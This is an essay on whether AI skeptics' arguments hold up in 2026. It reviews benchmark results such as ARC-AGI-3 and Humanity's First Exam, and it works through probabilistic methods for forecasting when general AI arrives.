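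When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

Part of that last jump came from a change in the test conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. A second setup, the "provider adapter", uses features from the model's developer to preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. It scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness,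 not the model* acknowledges that the site had wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the setup matters for GPT-5.6.

The standard scores in the last three rows come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | Best score |
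|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapter seems the fairer comparison with people, who remember more than their written notes after each move. But ARC Prize believes that a future general AI should manage with the standard setup, and the size of the gap suggests that models are still bad at deciding what they will need to remember. Even on the standard setup, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months.

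To get a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions on each level among only those who finished it. With the adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that the leading models play about as efficiently as people once the models have understood a game. It had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even when the machines won.

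Playing these games with AI is expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. That is $12.78 per attempt before bonuses, so the same money would have bought about 1,470 human attempts, far more than the number of games in the test. The score also counts only experience gained inside the game, not the enormous amount of text the model learned from beforehand.

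A skeptic might suspect that people supplied the winning method, and in July that was largely true of *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The harness got existing Claude models to 99% on the public games by making them write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened, and use it to plan. By September, Astra was doing much of this for itself. In the standard setup, it invented an algebraic shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. When ARC Prize also let it run code, it wrote a navigation program for a maze game, then added programs for combat, for moving patrols, and for comparing its predictions with what happened.

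These results are strong evidence against the prediction that a machine will fail at unfamiliar tasks. The games were new to the model, but developers had 25 public games in the same format to practice on. ARC Prize does not call Astra general AI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life often lacks.

### Learning from few examples and learning on the job

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a skeptical essay posted online, lists six abilities that general AI needs, including generalization, data efficiency (learning from few examples) and continual learning (learning after the original training ends). It says that large language models "have made no progress on any of these problems". That claim is no longer reasonable for generalization, because Astra learned unfamiliar games with less practice than most of the people who beat them.

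Data efficiency is harder to judge because Astra started with so much knowledge. Systems that start with almost none are a better test. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small neural network from scratch on about a thousand ARC puzzles in 90 minutes on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard in the 2026 competition. So neural networks can learn a fair amount from very little data, at least in a domain as narrow as colored-grid puzzles. Vakde points out that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, so his network had to recombine concepts rather than learn new ones.

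Chollet (2025) did not think that ever-larger training runs would solve the problem, and said in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". The 2026 scores don't refute this, because developers had also improved the training that follows pretraining and the software that manages a model's memory. The scores do show that a plateau in one method need not delay progress in the field for long.

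There is much less evidence about continual learning. The closest evidence comes from *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, in which Frieder (2026) built a system that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard using an open-source model on a single graphics card. Nobody trained the model on the test games. As the system plays, it saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which it can still read after its working memory fills up and resets.

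This is learning in the way a person learns by keeping a notebook, but the network doesn't change. Frieder's system also had only nine hours for all the games. After six months in an office, an employee knows which supplier is always late and whose figures need checking, and has probably never written most of it down. Astra's drop from 99.9% to 62.7% when it had to rely on its own notes is a reason to doubt that files can replace this kind of knowledge yet. Developers partly compensate by releasing new models every few months, but a new model has no more information about that particular office than the old one did.

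### Easy questions

Unlike most AI tests, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) consists of questions that people find easy. In one, the test-taker must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, they must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

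The five best of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every try and every variation, they averaged only 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

The five best models could get every family right given several tries, so they had the abilities but used them unreliably. Deep Blue, by contrast, could not play checkers at all. The visual errors fit the savant critique better, because systems that can prove famous conjectures would not be expected to have trouble with mugs. But people miscount things too, and a fair comparison between machines and people would need to have the people answer every question several times as well.

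SimpleBench, an older test of the same kind, has more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems. People no longer outperform every model on it, and its creators have crossed out the claim on its website that they do. The human average of 83.7% came from nine people, which is too few for a precise baseline.

### What 98% reliability means for a long job

A low error rate can still ruin a long piece of work. Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of getting each step of a 50-step job right, and any mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, the agent will finish the job correctly about 36% of the time (0.98^50). For a 100-step job, the figure is about 13%. On this reasoning, a system could do very well in a short demonstration and still be too unreliable for a week's work.

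However, real mistakes tend to cluster in jobs that are hard for the system, so they are not independent. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes in nine jobs out of ten but gets a fifth of the steps wrong in the tenth. It still averages 98% per step, yet it completes about 90% of the jobs. But retrying the failed jobs doesn't help much. Three attempts would raise the success rate from 36% to 74% if mistakes were independent and there were a reliable way to recognize a correct result, but they are hardly better than one if the mistakes are all in the same few jobs.

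An agent can also complete more jobs by checking its work. If it notices and fixes half of its mistakes, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 1%, and it completes 61% of 50-step jobs. If it fixes nine out of ten, it completes 90%. Checking is least useful where a mistake can't be undone, such as a payment to the wrong account, or where the agent makes the same mistake when it looks again. The visual errors in Humanity's First Exam may be of the second kind, since more reasoning did little to remove them.

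Results on long software tasks show that the simple calculation is too pessimistic. In May 2026 the best system succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 3.1 hours. If each minute of the person's work counts as one step, such a task has 186 steps, and an agent with a 98% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, would complete it only about 2% of the time. The system must have made far fewer mistakes than that or caught most of them.

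### Robots, code and forecasts

AI's abilities outside question-and-answer tests are still very uneven. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best performer, GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That failure rate would be unacceptable in a human warehouse worker. But a language model that can operate a body at all has a breadth that no earlier chess or Go program had.

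AI's results in software, supposedly its best subject, depend on the standard used. *FrontierCode 2.0*, from the coding company Cognition (2026), grades an AI-written change by whether the project's maintainers would accept it into their code. A change that works can still be unacceptable because it duplicates something the project already has or will be too hard to understand later. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Maintainers also reject plenty of human work, so a good programmer would not necessarily score near 100%.

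In forecasting, the gap between AI and human professionals has nearly closed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026. The professionals, working as a team, led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. This is particularly good evidence because the questions were about events that had not happened yet, so no developer could have trained a model on the answers.

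### How the choice of tests affects the answer

Most of the other tests have a selection problem. If people build a test from things that AI gets wrong, AI will do badly on it at first, then do well if developers train for it. Neither score measures how often AI would fail on an ordinary sample of human tasks.

The ARC series has had both problems. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version is designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes how each new version targets limitations that progress on the last one revealed. Low initial scores are therefore expected. The later rise in scores might partly reflect practice on public examples, which is why ARC Prize reserves other games for testing.

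Humanity's First Exam also selected for model failures. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if the failure would look absurd. This filter can easily let in chance errors. If every model had a 2% chance of getting a question wrong, there would be a 33% chance of at least one error in the 20 answers (1 − 0.98^20). Some questions were therefore probably included because of a chance error rather than a lasting weakness. Requiring failures to look absurd also selects for the kind of mistake that, on Chilson and Schwitzgebel's idea of "strange intelligence," we should expect even from a very capable system.

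Weaker models provide the best remaining evidence of savant-like skill. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Its skill with the puzzles in the first two versions hardly carried over to the games in the third, although some of the drop may come from the setup and the harsh scoring. GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 all scored above 90% on all three versions, so the pattern is not a permanent feature of language models.

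Some gaps in AI's abilities are closing quickly. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% in less than eight months, and Faisal reports that ARC Prize is preparing a fourth version, about inventing new ideas, for early 2027. Skeptics are right that testers keep finding new weaknesses, but finding them now takes harder tests than puzzles on grids of colored squares. Visual perception and consistency have improved but are still flawed, and physical control is further behind. The savant critique is now much weaker for short, self-contained tasks done on a computer. It is still plausible for jobs that last months and depend on what the worker learns along the way, which none of these tests measures.

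## How to put the skeptics' arguments into a forecast

A skeptic who doubts that AI can learn a job over several months has reason to expect general AI later, but that doubt alone doesn't imply a date. To forecast one, the skeptic has to estimate how likely the doubt is to be right and how long the problem would take to fix if it is.

### What "ten to a hundred years" leaves open

People who give this range rarely explain how they would distribute the probability within it. The simplest way is to spread it evenly. The range covers 90 years, so half the probability falls in the first 45, and the median is 10 + 45 = 55 years. The period from year 10 to year 20 gets 10/90, or about 11%.

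Someone who is unsure even of the rough timescale might instead spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of the years from 10 to 100. Every doubling then gets the same share, so arrival in 10 to 20 years is as likely as arrival in 40 to 80. The median is the square root of 10 × 100, or about 32 years, and the chance of arrival within 20 years is log(20/10) ÷ log(100/10), or about 30%.

| | Even over years | Even over the logarithm |
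|---|---|---|
| Median | 55 years | 32 years |
| Chance within 20 years | 11% | 30% |
| Chance within 30 years | 22% | 48% |
| Chance within 50 years | 44% | 70% |

The phrase "ten to a hundred years" fits both columns equally well. Both columns also rule out general AI before December 2036, which many people who use the phrase probably don't intend. They may mean something like an 80% range, with a 10% chance that general AI comes sooner and a 10% chance that it comes later.

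In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord forecasts when "transformative AI" will arrive. He means AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and would double the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038, 12 years away, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years, which is similar to the skeptics' range but starts lower. Forecasts with an upper end of 100 years can therefore have a median of 12, 32 or 55 years.

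### A forecast with two hypotheses

Many skeptics base their dates on a belief that current methods won't reach general AI. A forecast can treat that belief as uncertain by estimating dates both for the case where it is right and for the case where it is wrong, then weighting the two estimates by how likely each case is. All inputs in the following example are illustrative.

- If current methods suffice, general AI follows an exponential distribution with a median of 5 years. The chance that it still hasn't arrived halves every five years, to 25% after 10 years and 6.25% after 20. The chance that it has arrived is therefore 75% within 10 years and 93.75% within 20.
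- If an idea is missing, the dates follow the logarithmic spread, with a 0% chance within 10 years and a 30.1% chance within 20.

Suppose a skeptic puts a 20% weight on "suffice" and 80% on "missing". The combined chances are:

- within 10 years, 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0 = 15%;
- within 20 years, 0.2 × 0.9375 + 0.8 × 0.301 = 43%.

So a person who is 80% sure that an idea is missing should still give general AI a 43% chance by the end of 2046. All of the 15% comes from their 20% chance that no idea is missing.

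Now suppose some evidence turns up that is four times as likely if current methods suffice. It might be a system that, with no new idea behind it, learns an unfamiliar office job over six months. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by four. The odds on "suffice" were 20 to 80, or 1 to 4, so they become 4 to 4, which is a weight of 50%. The chances become:

- within 10 years, 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 37.5%;
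- within 20 years, 0.5 × 0.9375 + 0.5 × 0.301 = 62%.

The median falls from about 24 years to about 14.

Optimists and skeptics will disagree about the factor of four even if they agree on every fact about the mathematical proofs of 2026. An optimist may think the proofs were much more likely if current methods suffice than if they don't. A skeptic who regards mathematics as one more narrow skill will think the proofs were about equally likely either way, so the factor will be close to 1 and the forecast will barely change. Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. Two independent findings with a factor of four each would raise the weight from 20% to 80%, but two benchmark scores that rose because of the same new model are closer to one finding.

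Years without general AI are also evidence. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) reports Ord's view that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, that may indicate that algorithmic improvements alone can't reach general AI. In the example, someone who starts with 50% on "suffice" and sees no general AI for ten years should multiply that weight by 0.25, the chance of such a wait if current methods suffice, and the weight on "missing" by 1. That leaves 0.125 against 0.5, so the weight on "suffice" drops back to 20%.

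### What a missing idea does to the dates

The least defensible input in the example is the zero chance of general AI within ten years if an idea is missing. Nobody knows when an undiscovered idea will come, so nobody can be sure it will take a decade.

A more natural assumption is that the idea has the same chance of being discovered each year. Suppose the median wait is 30 years and developers then need five more to build a working system, about as long as it took to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. The median is then 35 years, and the 80% range runs from about 10 to 105 years, almost exactly the skeptics' range. But the chance of general AI within ten years is now 11%. With a 20% weight on "suffice", the combined ten-year chance rises from 15% to 24%, while the twenty-year chance barely changes, at 42%.

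Assuming that an idea is missing also makes the forecast much wider. The 80% range runs from about nine months to 17 years if current methods suffice, but spans about 95 years if an idea is missing. A skeptic who thinks an idea is missing should therefore move the median later and be less sure of it.

Stuart Russell's story about Rutherford and Szilard illustrates how suddenly an idea can come. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the day after Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy. But he didn't establish that uranium was a promising material until March 1939, and Fermi's team ran the first reactor in December 1942, nine years after Szilard's idea. The story is a reason to allow for early discoveries, but not to expect a finished technology immediately afterward.

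Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, adds two more cases. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.

Yudkowsky, who has worked on the risks of advanced AI for decades, argues that researchers say a technology is far off when they can't see how to build it, and that this feels the same whether the technology is fifty years away or two. He also argues that progress depends on the people who know most, so everyone else is likely to be surprised. If he is right, "I can't see how to do it" is very weak evidence that general AI is far off. Suppose 95% of experts would say it if general AI were decades away and 80% would if it were five years away. Hearing one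 expert say it would multiply the odds of "decades away" by only 1.19, raising a 50% probability to 54%.

Yudkowsky also describes a panel of well-known AI researchers who had just agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could *not* do within two years. After a silence, one tentatively suggested a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any, and another tentatively suggested a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can tell what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, a system scored about 70% on the schemas. The question is still a good one to ask, because somebody who is confident about what AI won't do by 2046 ought to be able to name several things it won't do by the end of 2028.

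### Are the famous surprises typical?

*Failures in technology forecasting*, a reply to Ord and Yudkowsky, accepts much of their conclusion but argues that their historical cases are weaker than they look. Wright's remark comes from his later recollection, and he doesn't seem to have published it as a forecast. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" but explained that he meant 10%, and events with that probability happen one time in ten. Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a method, so it was not a coincidence that Szilard thought of one soon afterwards.

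The bigger problem is selection, because people tell stories about the experts who were wrong and rarely about those who said in 1960 that fusion power was a long way off. If experts had made a thousand forecasts that some technology was decades away, and 99% of them were right, an essayist could still choose from ten failures. Finding four is therefore about as likely whether experts are nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

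In a comment on the reply, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that selected cases are still some evidence if they come from a small set. If there have been only a hundred really important technologies, and aircraft and nuclear weapons both took nearly everyone by surprise, the rate of such surprises is at least 2%. That rules out a probability of zero, but it doesn't justify 50%.

Some skeptics go further than calling general AI distant. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi has argued that because nobody has a roadmap to general AI, there is no rational basis for concern about machines smarter than us. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, rightly objects that this argument proves too much, since it applies to every technology that doesn't exist yet. By that standard, Einstein and Szilard had no rational basis for warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons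 in August 1939, and economists have none for predicting growth that depends on future inventions.

### One missing idea or many?

A better way for a skeptic to defend a late date is to argue that general AI needs many discoveries. The economist Robin Hanson explained why this matters in AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he used the term "lumpy" for progress that depends on a few big discoveries. If general AI depends on one big discovery that takes 200 years on average, there is a half-percent chance of it every year, including next year. If it depends on many small advances, the lucky breaks and delays average out, and it will take close to the expected time.

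Suppose the expected wait for general AI is 100 years. If only one idea is missing, there is an 18% chance of finding it within 20 years. If researchers need four ideas, one after another, with an average wait of 25 years for each, the chance drops to 0.9%. If they need a hundred ideas that take an average of a year each, it is practically zero. Anyone who is very confident that general AI won't arrive within 20 years therefore needs a stronger argument than the missing-idea hypothesis, which requires only one discovery.

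Hanson held a stronger view. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, because most innovation consists of small improvements and because researchers with long experience could tell that they weren't close. Many of those researchers have since moved their forecasts earlier. Small improvements are also what extra money, extra researchers and automated research are most likely to speed up, so we can't predict the date from a long list of missing steps unless we know how fast people and machines will work through it. We also don't know how long the list is. Ord observes that AI keeps going from poor scores to nearly perfect ones on each new benchmark, and that there may be one more layer of ability to master or ten.

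### Forecasts from base rates

Another approach is to ignore what today's systems can do and look only at how long people have been trying to build general AI. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Every year this person learns how much effort researchers have put in and that they haven't yet succeeded. Davidson defines general AI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

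Davidson starts with Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. If each year is one attempt, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of failing every year through 2036 was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 65/81, or 80%, so the rule gives a 20% chance of general AI by 2036.

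But before any failures, when n is zero, the rule gives a chance of 1/2, which in 1956 would have meant an even chance of building general AI in the first year. Davidson considers other ambitious technologies that researchers have seriously tried to build, and settles on a first-year chance of about 1 in 300. The rule then becomes 1/(n + 300), and the chance of general AI by 2036 falls to 1 − 363/379, or about 4%. First-year chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 give about 1% and 9%.

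Counting years as attempts treats 1960 and 2020 alike, although far more people were working on AI in 2020, with much more computing power. The central estimate rises from 4% to 8% if an attempt is instead a fixed percentage increase in total research effort, and to 15% if an attempt is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used for the largest systems. Davidson's overall estimate was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

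Davidson concludes that the failure to build general AI so far is not strong evidence that it is far away, although these numbers look like support for the skeptics. In the 1-in-300 version, six more years of failure, from 2021 to 2026, lower the next year's chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. A forecast below about 5% for 2036 would have to come mainly from a belief, held before research started, that general AI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

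Davidson also meant the result as a starting point, since it assumes a person in isolation who has never heard of ChatGPT. If the AI capabilities of December 2026 are ten times as likely in a world where general AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, odds of 8 to 92 become 80 to 92, and the probability rises from 8% to 47%. With a factor of four, it rises to 26%. The forecast depends more on this factor than on the starting point, and the factor can't be estimated from the base rate.

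A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's illustrated guide to Davidson's model, calls the model "useless" because there was never a clear-cut first trial with a sensible probability. That is a fair criticism of any single number the model produces, but the range of results is still informative. Davidson's main variations put the probability of general AI by 2036 between 1% and 28%, so the length of the search alone can't justify near-certainty that general AI won't arrive in the next ten years, or a belief that it probably will.

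### How much weight to give the experts

Most people who adopt a skeptical timeline do so because an expert holds it. How much the experts' views should change their forecasts depends partly on how many separate reasons the experts have.

Suppose ten experts say that an idea is missing, and each is twice as likely to say so if it is true than if it is false. If they reached their opinions independently, the odds double ten times, and a person who began at 50% should end up at 99.9%. If all ten are repeating one assumption from graduate school, the odds double only once, and the person should stop at 67%. Real experts are somewhere in between. According to The Verge, Martin Ford noticed in his 2018 interviews that researchers with a background in deep learning tended to expect progress from neural networks, while those from other parts of AI tended to think that general AI would need additional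 approaches, such as symbolic logic. Their training seems to have shaped their answers, so a large majority of skeptics or optimists is weaker evidence than it looks. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* describes the group's main dispute with people who expect slow progress as "paradigmatic", meaning that the two camps start from different assumptions.

Averaging experts' forecasts only makes sense when they are predicting the same thing. Suppose one expert gives a 50% chance within ten years to a machine that matches an ordinary person, and another gives 20% to a machine that beats every specialist. They may agree completely, and their average of 35% isn't the probability of either event. Ord suggests combining the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, who all predicted when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs but had very different medians.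 More generally, Ord advises making a broad forecast when informed people persistently disagree, because in any such dispute the other side sees more clearly about half the time. A reader who finds one side's reasons much better can still give that side more weight, as long as the other side's dates keep a meaningful probability.

Interests are harder to adjust for. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Suppose the head of an AI company would call general AI close 90% of the time if it were close, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because investors like to hear it. The statement is then weak evidence that general AI is close, and multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the same person says that general AI is *not* close, the odds that it isn't close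 are multiplied by four (40% to 10%). Skeptics have interests too, such as selling books and getting funding for rival methods, so a skeptic who moves a date earlier also deserves extra attention.

AI researchers' expertise also has limits. Cantrill (2026), in *Fool's Expertise*, argues that Hinton's prediction about radiologists failed because he didn't know the job, which involves much more than interpreting images. Hinton knew what neural networks could learn but misjudged the work they would have to do in a hospital. A forecast of general AI covers nearly every profession, so AI researchers are well placed to judge whether a method will keep improving but poorly placed to judge when it will be able to do everyone else's work. This counts against confident early dates more than late ones, because outsiders tend to underestimate how much a job involves. It doesn't support skeptics' arguments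 about AI methods themselves.

### Responsible skepticism

Dan Williams, a philosopher who sympathizes with the skeptics, tries to state how far their case can reasonably go in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He describes a "superintelligence perspective" in which AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far better than any human at virtually every cognitive task, and those systems will transform the world soon after they arrive. Williams calls it "responsible AI scepticism" to doubt this while accepting that AI is improving rapidly. A responsible skeptic doesn't dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete, confidently predict that deep learning is about to stall, or assume that human abilities rest on something no machine could reproduce.

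Williams is skeptical partly because "crazy things rarely happen", so a prediction of the fastest transformation in history needs exceptional evidence. Davidson's 8% is one attempt to put a number on that attitude. But careful people have been wrong about AI before because they started from low probabilities. Williams notes that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and an AI system did so in July 2025.

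Williams says that none of the arguments for skepticism is conclusive, so responsible skeptics must allow that the other side may be right. Williams also says that the strongest arguments are only about speed and scale. They suggest that AI will improve more slowly and unevenly than enthusiasts expect, not that it won't improve.

The first limit is hard to meet in the two-hypothesis forecast. If "suffice" gives a 75% chance of general AI within ten years, a skeptic who wants an overall chance below 1% has to put less than 1.3% on "suffice" and be certain that a missing idea would take more than ten years. The savant critique and the search-space claim can't support that much confidence, even for someone who finds both convincing. They can support a weight of 20%, or perhaps 10%, and even the 10% weight leaves a 7.5% chance.

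### Large effects without general AI

A system has to do nearly everything to count as general AI, but it can have large effects by doing one thing very well. Suppose general AI requires ten abilities, and each has an 80% chance of reaching human level within ten years. If they are independent, the chance that all ten do so is 11% (0.8^10), but the expected number is eight. A skeptic could therefore be right that general AI won't arrive in that time, even if machines take over most of the work that those abilities make possible.

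Williams points out that in 2026 AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. A bank with one of those flaws in its payment system has the same problem even if the AI that found it fails at simple tasks such as counting coffee mugs. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that AI abilities won't all reach human level at the same time, so when the last one does, the earlier ones will probably be far above it. By then, the strongest abilities would have been changing the world for years.

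Skeptics can accept all this without changing their timelines. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can't build superintelligent AI, but that the attempt can still do damage. Ord avoids the problem of definitions by forecasting effects directly, such as AI making half of all people permanently unemployable or doubling the global rate of technological progress.

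Effects could also come after general AI. Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who still lacks the experience, relationships and trust needed to run a large company. Some of that experience takes calendar time however many copies are running, because none of them can live through a recession before it happens. Ord thinks such a system might take anywhere from six months to 20 years to be ready for senior jobs, depending on the job. A superintelligence that arrived in 2035 might be ready for some of them in 2036 and for others only in 2055.
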